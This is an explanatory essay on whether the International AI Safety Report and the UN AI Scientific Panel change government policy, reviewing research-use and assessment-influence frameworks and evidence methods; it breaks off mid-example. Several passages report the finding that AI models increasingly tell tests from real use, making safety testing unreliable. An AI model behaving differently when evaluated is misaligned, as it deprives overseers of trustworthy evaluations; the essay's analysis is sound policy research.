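# The influence of international AI scientific assessments on policy

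## The assessments and the policies they were meant to inform

An international AI scientific assessment is a structured review in which appointed experts tell decision-makers in many countries what research shows about artificial intelligence. Governments have set up two since late 2023. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) covers all uses of AI except military ones. It published a preliminary report in July 2026.

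Governments asked for both assessments because they wanted help with decisions. Determining whether any decision changed as a result requires examining the policies, since the assessments alone can't show it. The answer depends a good deal on what one counts as a change and as a cause.

### Who asked, who wrote, and for which meeting

The older assessment originated at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Thirty nations at the summit agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI. The UK commissioned Bengio to produce the assessment and gave him a secretariat within its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

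An interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), followed in May 2024, in time for the AI Seoul Summit. It had 75 contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), involved about 100 experts and came out on 29 January 2025, for presentation at the AI Action Summit in Paris the next month. The field changes quickly, so the team began issuing shorter updates between editions, the first in October 2025.

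Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) released the second full edition in February 2026, for the AI Impact Summit in India. More than 30 people wrote it and had full discretion over the content; the government nominees gave only technical feedback. Earlier editions covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capability, partly to leave room for the UN's work. The 2024 and 2025 editions are therefore the ones to check for any influence on copyright rules.

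The UN Scientific Panel, by contrast, was created by UN member states, which decided to set it up in the Pact for the Future of September 2024 and fixed the details in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, they first met in March, and they had three months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The report appeared on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that the same resolution created.

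Bengio also co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the Panel's report cites the International AI Safety Report. A phrase in a government paper from autumn 2026 could therefore come from either report, or from the Safety Report by way of the Panel's.

### The calendar

The assessments closely follow the summit calendar. Other policy has followed its own schedule, and much of it changed in the summer of 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, around the time of the Geneva Dialogue the Trump administration issued two executive actions that favour voluntary measures, and the EU finalised its Digital Omnibus, which postpones duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

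| Date | Assessment | Policy event |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments agree to the future International AI Safety Report | Bletchley summit and declaration |
| May 2024 | Interim edition | AI Seoul Summit |
| September 2024 | States decide to create the UN Scientific Panel | Pact for the Future |
| January 2025 | First full edition | |
| February 2025 | | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| July 2025 | | EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code by which providers of general-purpose AI models can show compliance with the AI Act |
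| August 2025 | UN resolution sets the Panel's terms | The same resolution creates the Global Dialogue |
| October 2025 | First short update to the International AI Safety Report | |
| February 2026 | Second full edition; General Assembly appoints the UN Scientific Panel | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 1 July 2026 | UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report | |
| 6–7 July 2026 | | First Global Dialogue, Geneva |
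| Summer 2026 | | EU Digital Omnibus; US executive actions |
| May 2027 (planned) | UN Scientific Panel's next annual report | Second Global Dialogue, New York |

The dates in such a table don't show that each report produced the event beside it. The EU published its Code about six months after the first full edition, which is equally consistent with the Code borrowing from the report and with coincidence.

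Governments can also learn what an assessment contains well before its publication date. The advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report comments on drafts, and in 2024 its members included an official from the European Commission's digital department and another from the US Department of Commerce. The UN Scientific Panel has no such channel, because its members don't represent governments. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) by announcing that the assessment was going to every government that morning, which left delegations to Geneva less than a week with it.

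The Geneva meeting had little to decide. The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a place for discussion, and its co-chairs write a summary afterwards. Only the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, have the task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a later review of the Global Digital Compact, the digital annex to the Pact for the Future. A finding from July 2026 has to make it through a presentation, a summary and a round of consultations before it can inform anything like a decision. A lack of visible results from Geneva would be weak evidence against the Panel's influence, because it is still early.

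### Informing without recommending

Neither assessment is meant to prescribe policy. The UN General Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio and colleagues state that their report makes no specific policy recommendations and that neither it nor its advisory panel endorses any regulatory approach.

There is good reason to keep policy recommendations out of an assessment, because governments that disagree about regulation can then still endorse a common account of the facts. But this removes the easiest way to measure influence. Researchers can return to an expert commission's report after three years and count how many of its recommendations the government adopted, which they can't do for an assessment that makes none.

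Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that reliable safety testing before a model's release has become harder, in part because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A government could respond by requiring much more testing, by demanding other safeguards instead of relying on tests, or by funding research on better tests and delaying legislation until they exist. The assessment would have informed any of these policies. Showing that the finding mattered therefore requires reconstructing how officials got from the finding to the rule, which is difficult because that reasoning took place in a ministry and may have left no public trace.

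The problem is worse because ministers who want to act quickly and ministers who want to wait can both find support in the central message of the two assessments. Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act on weak evidence may lock in bad rules, and governments that wait for strong evidence may get it too late.

The United Nations report comes close to giving advice despite the restriction. Its chapter on governance describes a "balanced approach" that would combine binding law with softer instruments such as codes and standards. It calls platforms for dialogue between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical", and names a UN-based platform as "one promising option". That suggestion favours the institution that hosts the Panel. It would also be a poor test of the report's influence, because the General Assembly had created a UN dialogue on AI in August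 2025, before the Panel had any members.

More often, someone else makes the recommendation. At the launch, Guterres drew what he called "a single lesson" from the Panel's work and gave governments his own advice, "Do not wait." If a government now speeds up a bill, it may be responding to the Panel's evidence or to the Secretary-General's appeal, which he might well have made without a panel. Ministers have expressed their own hopes for the other assessment in its forewords. In the interim edition, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, hoped the report would be a catalyst for research and policy. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, wrote in the 2026 edition that its purpose was to help people shape national strategies. These statements are about as close as the sponsors come to defining success, and they are too vague to be used to judge whether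 the report has achieved it.

### Three kinds of use

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from Carol Weiss, an American scholar who spent years studying what the US government did with social research. Her 1979 article distinguishes seven meanings of "using" research, which are summarized in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Later writers reduced the list, and three labels are still in use. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) defines them, drawing on Weiss and on two British-based researchers, Sandra Nutley and Huw Davies. A hypothetical ministry drafting a rule that requires developers to test their AI models before release can illustrate all three.

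**Instrumental use** means that a finding changes a particular decision. For example, a ministry official might read in an assessment that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and then rewrite a draft policy so that developers must also monitor their models after release.

**Conceptual use** means that a finding changes how people understand a problem, without determining any decision by itself. Staff at the ministry have always thought of AI risk as the risk of faulty products. After reading the assessment, they start to treat deliberate misuse as a separate problem. The testing rule passes unchanged, but staff ask different questions the next time the ministry considers AI.

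**Symbolic use** means citing a finding to support a decision already made. For example, a minister has promised compulsory testing in an election campaign, and the policy is already drafted. An adviser then adds a footnote citing the assessment because it will look good in parliament.

One document can serve all these purposes at once. Two of Weiss's seven meanings fit none of the labels neatly, though, and both matter for AI. In her interactive model, researchers pool what they know with journalists, aides, interest groups and politicians, and no single contribution stands out afterwards. The other treats both research and policy as products of the intellectual fashions of their time. If an assessment and a law both respond to the same public concern, they will resemble each other even if neither influenced the other, so similar wording alone doesn't show influence.

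Weiss thought it "wildly optimistic" to expect instrumental use, in which a commissioned study steers the decision behind it. There must be a well-defined decision, made by people with the power to make it, and it must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and well supported, arrive before those people have made up their minds, and offend no strong political interest. The AI assessments meet some of these conditions by design, since their sponsors timed them for meetings of governments. They do badly on others, because a summit is at best a loosely defined decision, and the assessments report disagreement among experts, which is honest but makes the findings less clear.

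Weiss did allow that a study occasionally affects a decision directly, usually a narrow one at a fairly low level. If that holds for AI, instrumental use is more likely to appear in a testing protocol or the annex to a code than in a declaration signed by heads of government. It may not hold, because Weiss wrote about American social science in the 1970s, and few of those studies were backed by thirty governments. Her view that officials mostly use research to orient themselves to a problem has held up well, at least among people who work between research and policy. One of them, Conaway, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use, as she explains in *Carrie Conaway recommends "Research for policy's sake"*.

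The William T. Grant Foundation also lists process use, which is what people learn by taking part in research. This could be important for the AI assessments, because an official who spends months commenting on drafts may learn more than any reader of the finished report, and that learning will not appear in footnotes.

### Being cited, being used and making a difference

The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reports that many researchers have concluded that different purposes call for different definitions of the use of science. Assessing influence requires distinguishing three claims.

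An assessment is *cited* when a policy document names it, which anyone can check with a text search. It is *used* when somebody relied on it in one of the ways above, and showing that requires drafts, minutes or interviews. It *made a difference* if the policy would have been different without it. Most people mean this last claim when they talk about influence, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the assessment. The William T. Grant Foundation frames the test in much the same way, asking whether the research changed what would have happened anyway.

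The invented ministry shows the difference between citing an assessment, using it and changing policy because of it. The adviser cited the assessment in a footnote, but the testing rule would have been identical without it. The official who added monitoring after release used the assessment in the fullest sense, though she may cite nothing. Even so, her reading it may have made no difference to the policy if a colleague was about to raise the same point from a journal article.

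Symbolic use can determine whether a rule becomes law. If a footnote citing the assessment reassures a hesitant coalition partner whose votes the minister needs, the assessment has helped to pass the rule without shaping its content. Weiss recognized that research has a better chance of affecting the outcome when partisans are willing to fight for it, even if they had made up their minds beforehand.

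People can also use research without knowing it. The Foundation gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum without realising that research supports it. With AI, a second country whose officials have never opened the assessment might copy the ministry's testing rule, including the monitoring clause, into a law that doesn't mention the assessment. The clause may still be there because of the assessment, but a count of citations would show no influence in that country.

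## Why some assessments change policy: salience, credibility and legitimacy

Most research on why governments act on some international assessments and ignore others comes from environmental policy, which has had enough assessments to compare. Between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, experts completed two or three a year on climate change, ozone depletion and acid rain alone. A group of researchers centred on Harvard University spent about five years studying how such assessments fared. Researchers in other fields have since used the group's explanation. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for example, applies a version of it to expert advice on health.

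In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, the opening chapter of the group's main book, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) recall that they first expected an assessment's influence to depend mostly on what the report contained and how close its writers were to its users. A first round of case studies showed that the published report was the wrong thing to study in almost every case. Assessments that had any effect had it largely through the meetings, drafts and arguments before and after the report. The cases also suggested that accurate science was only one of three things an assessment needed.

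### Judgements that users make

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a working paper from the same group, defines the three qualities most fully. An assessment is salient to an official if it bears on a choice she faces. Salience depends partly on timing and scale. For example, a farmer needs to know when the rains will start in his district as well as how much rain the country will get. The assessment is credible if the official thinks its facts and explanations meet scientific standards, and legitimate if she thinks the people behind it followed a fair process and considered the interests and circumstances of everyone concerned.

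An assessment that lacks any one of these can fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large study from the 1990s, lacked salience. The governments it was written for, those that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, largely ignored it because it answered questions that had little to do with the decisions they faced. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988, had problems with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists and too little of their perspective. The imbalance persisted. *Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* found that 45% of countries had supplied no authors for the four reports from 1990 to 2007, while Europe and North America had supplied more than three-quarters of the total.

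Yet the IPCC became perhaps the best-known assessment in the world. An assessment can reach some governments even when others doubt its legitimacy, because salience, credibility and legitimacy are judgements that users make, and users disagree. In the American groundwater disputes that Cash and colleagues studied, a state official might trust a study by the state geological survey because the survey employs the best geologists in the state and submits its work to peer review. A local landowner might dismiss the same study because its authors don't know the conditions on his land.

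Few officials can check the science themselves, so most look at who took part, whether interests seem to have determined the results, and whether the organisation has been right before. One government might trust the International AI Safety Report because a famous computer scientist chaired it, while another distrusts the same edition because Britain commissioned it. Users are also more likely to find information credible or fair if others already do, so thirty governments that back an assessment may not all have judged it independently.

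The group has stated its main claim in a stronger and a weaker form. Clark and colleagues make the stronger claim that an assessment can influence a user only if that user sees it as having enough of all three qualities, a condition they call "necessary, but not sufficient." *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) makes the weaker claim that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they raise all three at once. A single clear exception would refute the stronger claim, but testing the weaker one would take a large set of cases because it could hold despite many exceptions.

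### Water models and rain forecasts

Several of the case studies compare places where people used scientific information with places where they didn't. David Cash's study for the book concerns the High Plains aquifer, the underground water that farms across much of the US Great Plains depend on. By 2002, there had been signs for 25 years that farmers were pumping too much. To set sensible limits, local water managers need a computer model that shows how fast the water level would fall under different rules.

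Starting in the 1970s, the manager of a local water district in southwest Nebraska and the county extension agent, who links farmers with university research, brought together the people who could build models of groundwater use. Farmers and state officials chose the questions, such as what would happen if pumping were capped or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Scientists from the US Geological Survey contributed the complex modelling and a network of peer reviewers. University researchers added economics and crop science, and the district's technicians took measurements from local wells. Several districts in Texas had no such go-betweens. By the late 1990s their managers had concluded that they needed to restrict pumping, but they had no model to show which restrictions would work and no evidence that would persuade local people to accept any.

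Cash and colleagues infer that the go-betweens made the difference by getting the farmers' questions into the models without letting farmers interfere with the science, in a process that all sides could join. The Texan managers wanted to act, so a lack of will doesn't explain why they had no model. But Nebraska and Texas differ in much else, including their water law, and comparing a handful of districts can't show which difference mattered. Nebraskans built models together and used them, but this doesn't show that they saved any water.

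Forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions and floods to others, allow a similar comparison. In 1994 American agencies and universities set up a centre to produce forecasts for Hawaii, Guam and other islands with ties to the United States. Its staff met regularly with water managers, farmers, emergency officials and the fishing industry to learn what they needed to know. They then used large climate models to produce forecasts for a particular stream or one side of an island. Local managers supplied some of the rainfall and river data, so the forecasts described places they knew, which made them easier to believe.

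Southern Africa had no equivalent. A research institute at Columbia University in New York began to fill part of the gap, but struggled because it was a foreign organisation. Local farmers got the forecasts late and didn't know how to interpret them. But in Zimbabwe, the subject of Anthony Patt's chapter in the book, some farmers did use rainfall forecasts when they decided what to plant.

This account gives the Pacific centre much of the credit, but poverty is another possible explanation. Some African farmers may have been too poor to act on any forecast, however good, since a drought warning is of little use to someone who can't afford different seed. If we call this a lack of salience, the term covers almost anything that stops people from using information.

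Neither case closely resembles a report on AI for heads of government. Clark and colleagues included the aquifer study as an analogy because it let them compare institutions more closely than a global assessment would. Many more people shape an AI law than a planting decision, and some of them stand to lose from the law.

### When one quality costs another

Organisers often can't raise one of the three qualities without lowering another. Involving officials makes the report more likely to answer their questions, but outsiders may suspect that politics influenced the findings. If organisers exclude officials to protect the report's credibility, they risk missing what officials need. Similarly, scientists in conventional plant-breeding programmes excluded farmers from trials to keep the experiments standardised, and ended up with crops that lacked the taste and storage qualities farmers wanted.

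Government nominees comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. This helps the writers learn what officials want to know, but it also gives sceptics grounds to ask what the officials got changed. The UN Scientific Panel has no such channel, which protects its independence but probably means that its members know less about the decisions ministries are about to take.

A wide membership can make an assessment more legitimate, but it usually makes it slower. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes the IPCC's process. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau then selects authors, considering region, gender and discipline as well as expertise. The authors meet repeatedly to reach agreement through debate, without voting, and each report goes through several rounds of outside review. The IPCC has produced six full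 assessments in 37 years this way. An AI assessment on that schedule would describe models that hardly anyone still used, and the loss of salience would offset much of the gain in legitimacy. Sarkki and colleagues (2014) studied such trade-offs, including those between speed and quality and between clarity and complexity.

Sometimes the same step improves an assessment's salience, credibility and legitimacy. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, scientists estimated their size partly from the catches of the offshore fleet. They had no comparable way to include the inshore fishermen, who were catching less and less and disputed that the stock was healthy. Counting the inshore catches would have been fairer and would probably have made the estimate more accurate.

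Organisers can also pursue salience, credibility and legitimacy at different times. The US National Assessment of Climate Change first gathered regional groups to decide which questions to ask, then left more of the analysis to selected experts. This approach requires time for both stages, and the UN Scientific Panel's three months were probably too short.

### Boundary organisations

The Nebraska managers and the Pacific forecasting centre are what scholars call boundary organisations, bodies that manage the exchange between experts and decision-makers. They translate between the two groups and settle disputes about who decides what. In Nebraska, this meant farmers could influence the questions while scientists kept control of the methods and peer review. The model also helped because people with different purposes could work on it together. A farmer could use it to think about next year's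 crop, and a hydrologist could use it to study the aquifer.

A go-between is more likely to be fair if both sides can punish it for being unfair. The Nebraska district manager works for a locally elected board that can fire him, but he must also follow state regulations. The extension agent answers to a local board and to a university department. The Pacific centre depends on a US government agency for money and on local managers for cooperation, and the managers can stop cooperating if the forecasts are no use to them.

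Canada's scientific committee for the Atlantic fisheries was deeply embedded in the fisheries department. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, inshore fishermen distrusted the committee's work because they thought the department was political. The department later opened the process to more people. Cash and colleagues report that preliminary interviews suggested this had made the assessments more credible and legitimate, though such interviews are weak evidence.

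The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report only partly meets the standard that a boundary organisation be accountable to both scientists and officials. It sits in the UK's AI Safety Institute, close to both groups, but the other governments that use the report cannot hold it to account as Britain can. Whether this matters presumably depends on how much those governments trust Britain.

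### Circularity, power and what officials want

The framework's most serious weakness is that researchers often judge the three qualities after they know whether an assessment changed policy. Officials will probably tell an interviewer that an assessment was relevant, trustworthy and fair if their government acted on it, and find fault with it if their government ignored it. The three qualities then restate the outcome rather than explain it. Heink and colleagues argued in 2015 that the concepts are also hard to define precisely enough to measure.

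The idea of a threshold makes this problem worse. Cash and colleagues write that their point is "not where the thresholds are, but simply that they exist", and they allow the thresholds to differ between issues and change over time. If an assessment succeeds despite looking unfair, a defender of the framework can always reply that the threshold for legitimacy was low in that case. Later work has not removed the difficulty. *From regional climate models to usable information* requires information to be salient, credible and legitimate "enough", but leaves open how much is enough.

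Writers also define these terms differently. Bommasani considers an effort to reach scientific consensus legitimate if the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join, and considers the result credible only if the process was legitimate. An AI assessment could meet that standard of legitimacy and still seem unfair to a developing country. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore agree on the facts about an assessment but disagree about whether it is legitimate.

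Clark and colleagues set out to explore propositions and wanted other scholars to test them. One way to avoid circularity in such tests is to record an assessment's design before anyone knows its effects. Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Information as Influence*, point to the rules about who takes part, how the organisers frame the problem and what the report covers. Researchers can usually establish these by the day of publication. They are still only indirect evidence, because a long list of participating countries doesn't prove that any of their governments felt heard. It would be better to ask officials what they think of an assessment before they make the decision it is meant to inform.

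Another objection is that power and interests explain more than the three qualities do, and two of the book's own chapters support it. Wendy Torrance examines why the 1985 Villach assessment transformed the politics of climate change when earlier assessments had failed to. Stacy VanDeveer looks at the growing influence of acid-rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe. Both largely credit changes in the wider political context rather than in the assessments.

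In *European Politics with a Scientific Face*, VanDeveer suggests that officials may have learned from the acid-rain assessments mainly where the major players intended to take European policy, which gave smaller states a reason to pay attention. A ministry could use such an assessment without believing any of its science. A small country that quotes the International AI Safety Report today might likewise be trying to stay aligned with the EU or the UK.

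Power explains less well why countries in similar positions respond differently. Liliana Andonova's chapter compares Poland and Bulgaria, two formerly communist countries that both hoped to join the EU. They responded differently to assessments commissioned by the EU and the World Bank, which she attributes to how the assessors worked, from collecting the data to producing the final reports. This is the right kind of comparison because both governments had similar reasons to please the EU, but it covers only two countries, and they differed in other ways.

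Other findings fit either account. Frank Biermann observes in his chapter that global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. Indian officials may have thought the process unfair, or seen little advantage for India in the policies the assessments supported. A defender of the framework could call the second reason a lack of salience, but salience would then just mean serving India's interests.

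Officials may also want things that the framework leaves out. Dunn and Laing argued in 2017 that policy-makers care more about whether research is applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible than about salience, credibility and legitimacy. Applicability and timeliness overlap with salience as Cash and colleagues define it, since information that arrives late or doesn't fit the decision isn't salient. Accessibility is harder to fit into the framework, because an official can consider a report relevant, sound and fair and still not use it if it's too long to read before a meeting. Opponents of a policy can also attack an assessment's credibility by seizing on the uncertainties it admits, and more science may then deepen the dispute.

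### What would count against the framework

The framework is useful for AI only if it makes predictions that could be wrong. These four could be, but there are so few AI assessments that any early test of them will be rough.

1. No government will change a binding rule because of an assessment that it had publicly dismissed as irrelevant, unscientific or unfair. This follows from the strong form of the claim, so one well-documented exception would be enough to refute it.

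2. Findings that bear on a decision already under way will reach policy more often than equally well-supported findings that don't. A body that is writing rules for testing AI models when an edition appears should take more from the pages on testing than from those on the labour market. The prediction fails if officials mostly pick up whatever got the most press coverage.

3. Governments that helped to produce an assessment will use it more than similar governments that did not. The difficulty is that governments already interested in AI are the likeliest to join in. The UN Scientific Panel offers a way round this. Some countries had no nominee on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report but now have a national on the UN Scientific Panel. If legitimacy depends on taking part, their officials should make more use of the Panel's reports than they made of the Safety Report.

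4. Some governments that think well of an assessment will change a policy in a direction they had previously resisted. This is where the framework and the argument from power differ most clearly. If every government that uses the assessments turns out to have used them only for what it already wanted to do, interests explain the pattern, and the three qualities add little.

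## How influence on a policy can be shown

Testing any of these predictions requires evidence that a particular assessment changed a particular policy. Suppose that a few months after the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, the hypothetical ministry issued its rule requiring developers to monitor AI models after release. The rule fits the report's warning about unreliable tests, but it could have had other causes. Evaluators would need to work out how much the report contributed to the rule, which they call the attribution problem.

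Influence on policy is harder to show for assessments than for most research. An assessment summarises published studies, so nearly every finding in it was available somewhere else first. For example, an official who drafted a monitoring rule may have learned from the assessment that AI models can recognise tests, but may also have learned it from the original paper or from a colleague who heard about it at a conference. Governments also hear from their own safety institutes, AI companies, campaign groups and each other, and many of these sources follow the same research.

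Governments also tend to commission reports on issues they already plan to act on. The countries that met at Bletchley were already worried about AI risks, and some would presumably have written AI rules even without the report.

Researchers who study real policies have to look for evidence of influence in the history of each one. They cannot settle the question with an experiment that gives a report to some officials and not to others, because a published assessment is available to every government.

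### Counting citations

The easiest evidence of influence to look for is a citation in a policy document. Since 2019 Overton, a London company, has built a searchable database of policy documents and the sources they cite. Szomszor and Adie (2022) describe in *Overton* how the company, where Adie works, collects these documents. Its software crawls the websites of governments, intergovernmental organisations, think tanks and charities for documents ranging from white papers to parliamentary transcripts. A citation in Overton may therefore come from a think tank that has no power to make policy.

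According to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*, the software then splits each document into paragraphs and scores each one for signs of a reference, such as italics, authors' names or "et al." If a paragraph scores high enough, the software extracts the reference's title, source and year. It looks for a match in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, or among the policy documents Overton already holds. The company would rather miss a reference than get one wrong. It aims for at least 98% of matches to be correct and for the software to catch at least 80% of references to scholarly works.

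In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined all of the roughly 17.5 million documents in the database as of June 2025. Only 7.7% contained a scholarly reference that the software could detect. The share was 31% for think tanks and 20.9% for intergovernmental organisations, but only 4.7% for governments, whose decisions matter most here. Documents about law had the fewest scholarly references of any broad topic. The United States accounted for 40% of all documents and English for 67%, while Asia, Africa and Latin America were underrepresented. Part of the gap between governments and other organisations may be technical, since the software is poor at detecting references in Chinese or Japanese and references to local literature that Crossref doesn't list. Some officials also consult research without citing it.

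Citations to AI assessments are also hard to track. Governments and the UN publish these assessments as official reports, which may be missing from Crossref, and Overton can match such a report only if it has indexed it separately. Overton also warns that it sometimes credits a citation to the wrong document when several in a series share a title. The full editions of the International AI Safety Report share both a title and a chair, so citations to one edition could easily be counted toward another. Researchers can't simply search for every mention of a report either, as a team at UNU, the UN's university, found when it wanted to do so for its own publications.

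Citation trends over time are no more reliable, because the Overton database has grown. It held 4.5 million documents when Szomszor and Adie studied it, about a quarter of the number available to Murat and colleagues. An assessment's citation count could rise from one year to the next just because Overton had found more documents.

Even a perfect count of citations would not show whether the cited work influenced policy. Szomszor and Adie compared citation counts with the scores that British assessors gave to universities' accounts of their research's impact, and found that the two were correlated in some disciplines. This is some evidence that citations reflect influence. But in many of those accounts, universities offered citations by policy organisations as proof of impact, so the assessors may partly have been scoring the same citations that the database counts.

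For *Does citation matter?* (2018), Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues collected and read 86 documents on childhood obesity that the government of New South Wales, Australia, had produced between 2000 and 2015. Over a quarter were not public, so the researchers had to request them from the health ministry. Documents about particular programmes were harder to find than general plans, which is a problem because Weiss expected direct use of research to appear in narrow, low-level decisions. Only 21 of the 86 were public and cited peer-reviewed research on obesity.

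Newson and colleagues found that officials mostly cited research to support an argument or a choice of solution. They could not always tell whether the research had affected the policy, and officials had also considered research they did not cite. They concluded that a citation showed the research was accessible and relevant, but did not always show that it had any influence. They thought the link between research and policy might be easier to show for clinical guidelines, whose writers review the research and base their recommendations directly on it, but few AI laws are made that way.

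### Comparing drafts and asking drafters

Citations in a final policy text show only the sources officials chose to name. A researcher who can get the earlier drafts can find the one in which a provision first appears and check what the drafters had received just before. For example, if a monitoring rule is missing from a January draft, an assessment comes out in February, and the rule appears in an April draft in much the same words as the assessment, then the assessment is a serious candidate for the rule's source.

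The more closely a policy's wording matches a report's, the stronger the evidence that the report influenced it. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, works through an example in which one organisation's report may have influenced another's strategy. Broad agreement between the two texts is weak evidence of influence, because many institutions may hold the same view. Long identical passages are much stronger evidence, because they seldom arise by chance. The absence of such passages is only weak evidence against influence, because people who borrow an idea often put it in their own words.

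An assessment and a policy can share wording even if the assessment didn't influence the policy. Both may have borrowed from a third text, or the assessment may have taken the phrase from a policy proposal. A policy that predates the publication of the International AI Safety Report may still draw on it, since some governments see drafts. Comparing wording also requires policy drafts that outsiders can read. These exist for the EU's Code of Practice, but ministries often don't publish theirs.

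Drafts seldom record the reasons for changes, so researchers also interview the people who made them. Interviews can reveal conversations and discarded options that were never written down. But an official interviewed two years later has read other things since, and may credit the report she remembers best. She may also want to please the interviewer. Befani gives the example of an interviewee who is on good terms with an organisation and credits it with influence. An evaluator who hopes for that answer may treat it as conclusive and never ask what the interviewee had to gain. Officials may also understate a report's influence if their minister wants credit for the idea. It probably helps to ask where a rule came from before mentioning the report.

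Several interviews can add up to strong evidence if the officials reached their answers independently, a condition that evaluators may overlook. Suppose an official has a 0.6 chance of crediting the report if it mattered and a 0.4 chance if it didn't. Befani calculates that, starting from even odds, one official crediting the report raises the probability that it mattered to 0.6, six raise it to 0.92, and ten raise it to more than 0.98. But if ten members of one working group have agreed what to tell evaluators, their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Befani adds that staff may have more reason to agree on a story when it is false but they want evaluators to believe it.

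### Contribution analysis

*Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) describes a way to combine these pieces of evidence when an experiment isn't practical. The evaluator first states the cause-and-effect question, then writes a theory of change, which is a step-by-step account of how the programme was supposed to produce its result. For the monitoring rule, the account might be that an official read the chapter on testing, argued for monitoring at a meeting and got it into a draft, and that the provision remained after consultation with industry.

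The evaluator next gathers the existing evidence for each step and writes a "contribution story", including the challenges to it. The story should cover other influences from the start. For example, a widely reported accident with an AI system might have persuaded the ministry on its own. If the evidence is weakest for the meeting, the evaluator looks for minutes or interviews the people who attended, and then revises the story.

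Mayne also argues, in a later brief that BetterEvaluation's *Making causal claims* summarises, that a programme makes a difference if it was a necessary part of a package of factors that together produced the result. A report will rarely change a law without a willing minister and enough votes in parliament, but it still counts as a cause if the minister and the votes would not have been enough without it.

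The weakness of contribution analysis is that a well-informed evaluator can write a plausible story about almost any report's influence. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, object that such approaches give evaluators no guidance on how strongly their data support a claim. Mayne himself came to favour adding a method that provides this guidance. In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne combine contribution analysis with process tracing, and describe the aim as raising confidence that a programme had an impact rather than measuring the impact.

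### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim within one case by looking for the traces that the claim and its rivals would each leave. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence into four tests, adapting earlier work by Andrew Bennett and Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in whether a claim must pass to survive, and in whether passing is enough to confirm it. Applied to the claim that the report led to the monitoring rule, they might look like this:

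| Test | Evidence to look for | If the evidence exists | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | One of the drafters attended a briefing on the report | The claim is slightly more plausible | The claim is slightly weaker |
| Hoop | The drafters had access to some version of the report before they wrote the rule | The claim survives, unconfirmed | The claim is false |
| Smoking gun | A drafter wrote at the time that the rule came from the report | The claim has strong support | The claim is somewhat weaker |
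| Doubly decisive | Complete records trace the rule to the report and to nothing else | The claim is true and its rivals are false | The claim is false |

Doubly decisive evidence is rare in social science, so researchers usually have to combine several weaker tests to get the same result.

The kind of test a piece of evidence provides depends on what the researcher assumes. Collier illustrates this with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone kills a racehorse trainer with a savage blow. One suspect, Simpson, is timid. If timid men never commit savage murders, Simpson has failed a hoop test and is innocent. If they only seldom do, his timidity is a straw in the wind and he remains a suspect. The same applies to a monitoring rule that the ministry drafted before the report was published. The date would rule out any influence from the report if the ministry could not have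 seen it before publication, but not if one of its officials had commented on a draft.

In a note added in 2019, Collier recommends two improvements. One, from Sherry Zaks, is to stop assuming that only one explanation can be right. A campaign group may have lobbied for the monitoring rule and cited the report to the ministry, in which case evidence of the lobbying doesn't count against the report's influence. The other is to treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree, which researchers can do with Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief given new evidence.

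### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A researcher estimates the probability that the report caused the monitoring clause at 0.3. She then finds that the law's preamble cites the report. She estimates the probability of such a citation at 0.9 if the report caused the clause and at 0.6 if it didn't, because ministries like to cite well-known reports anyway.

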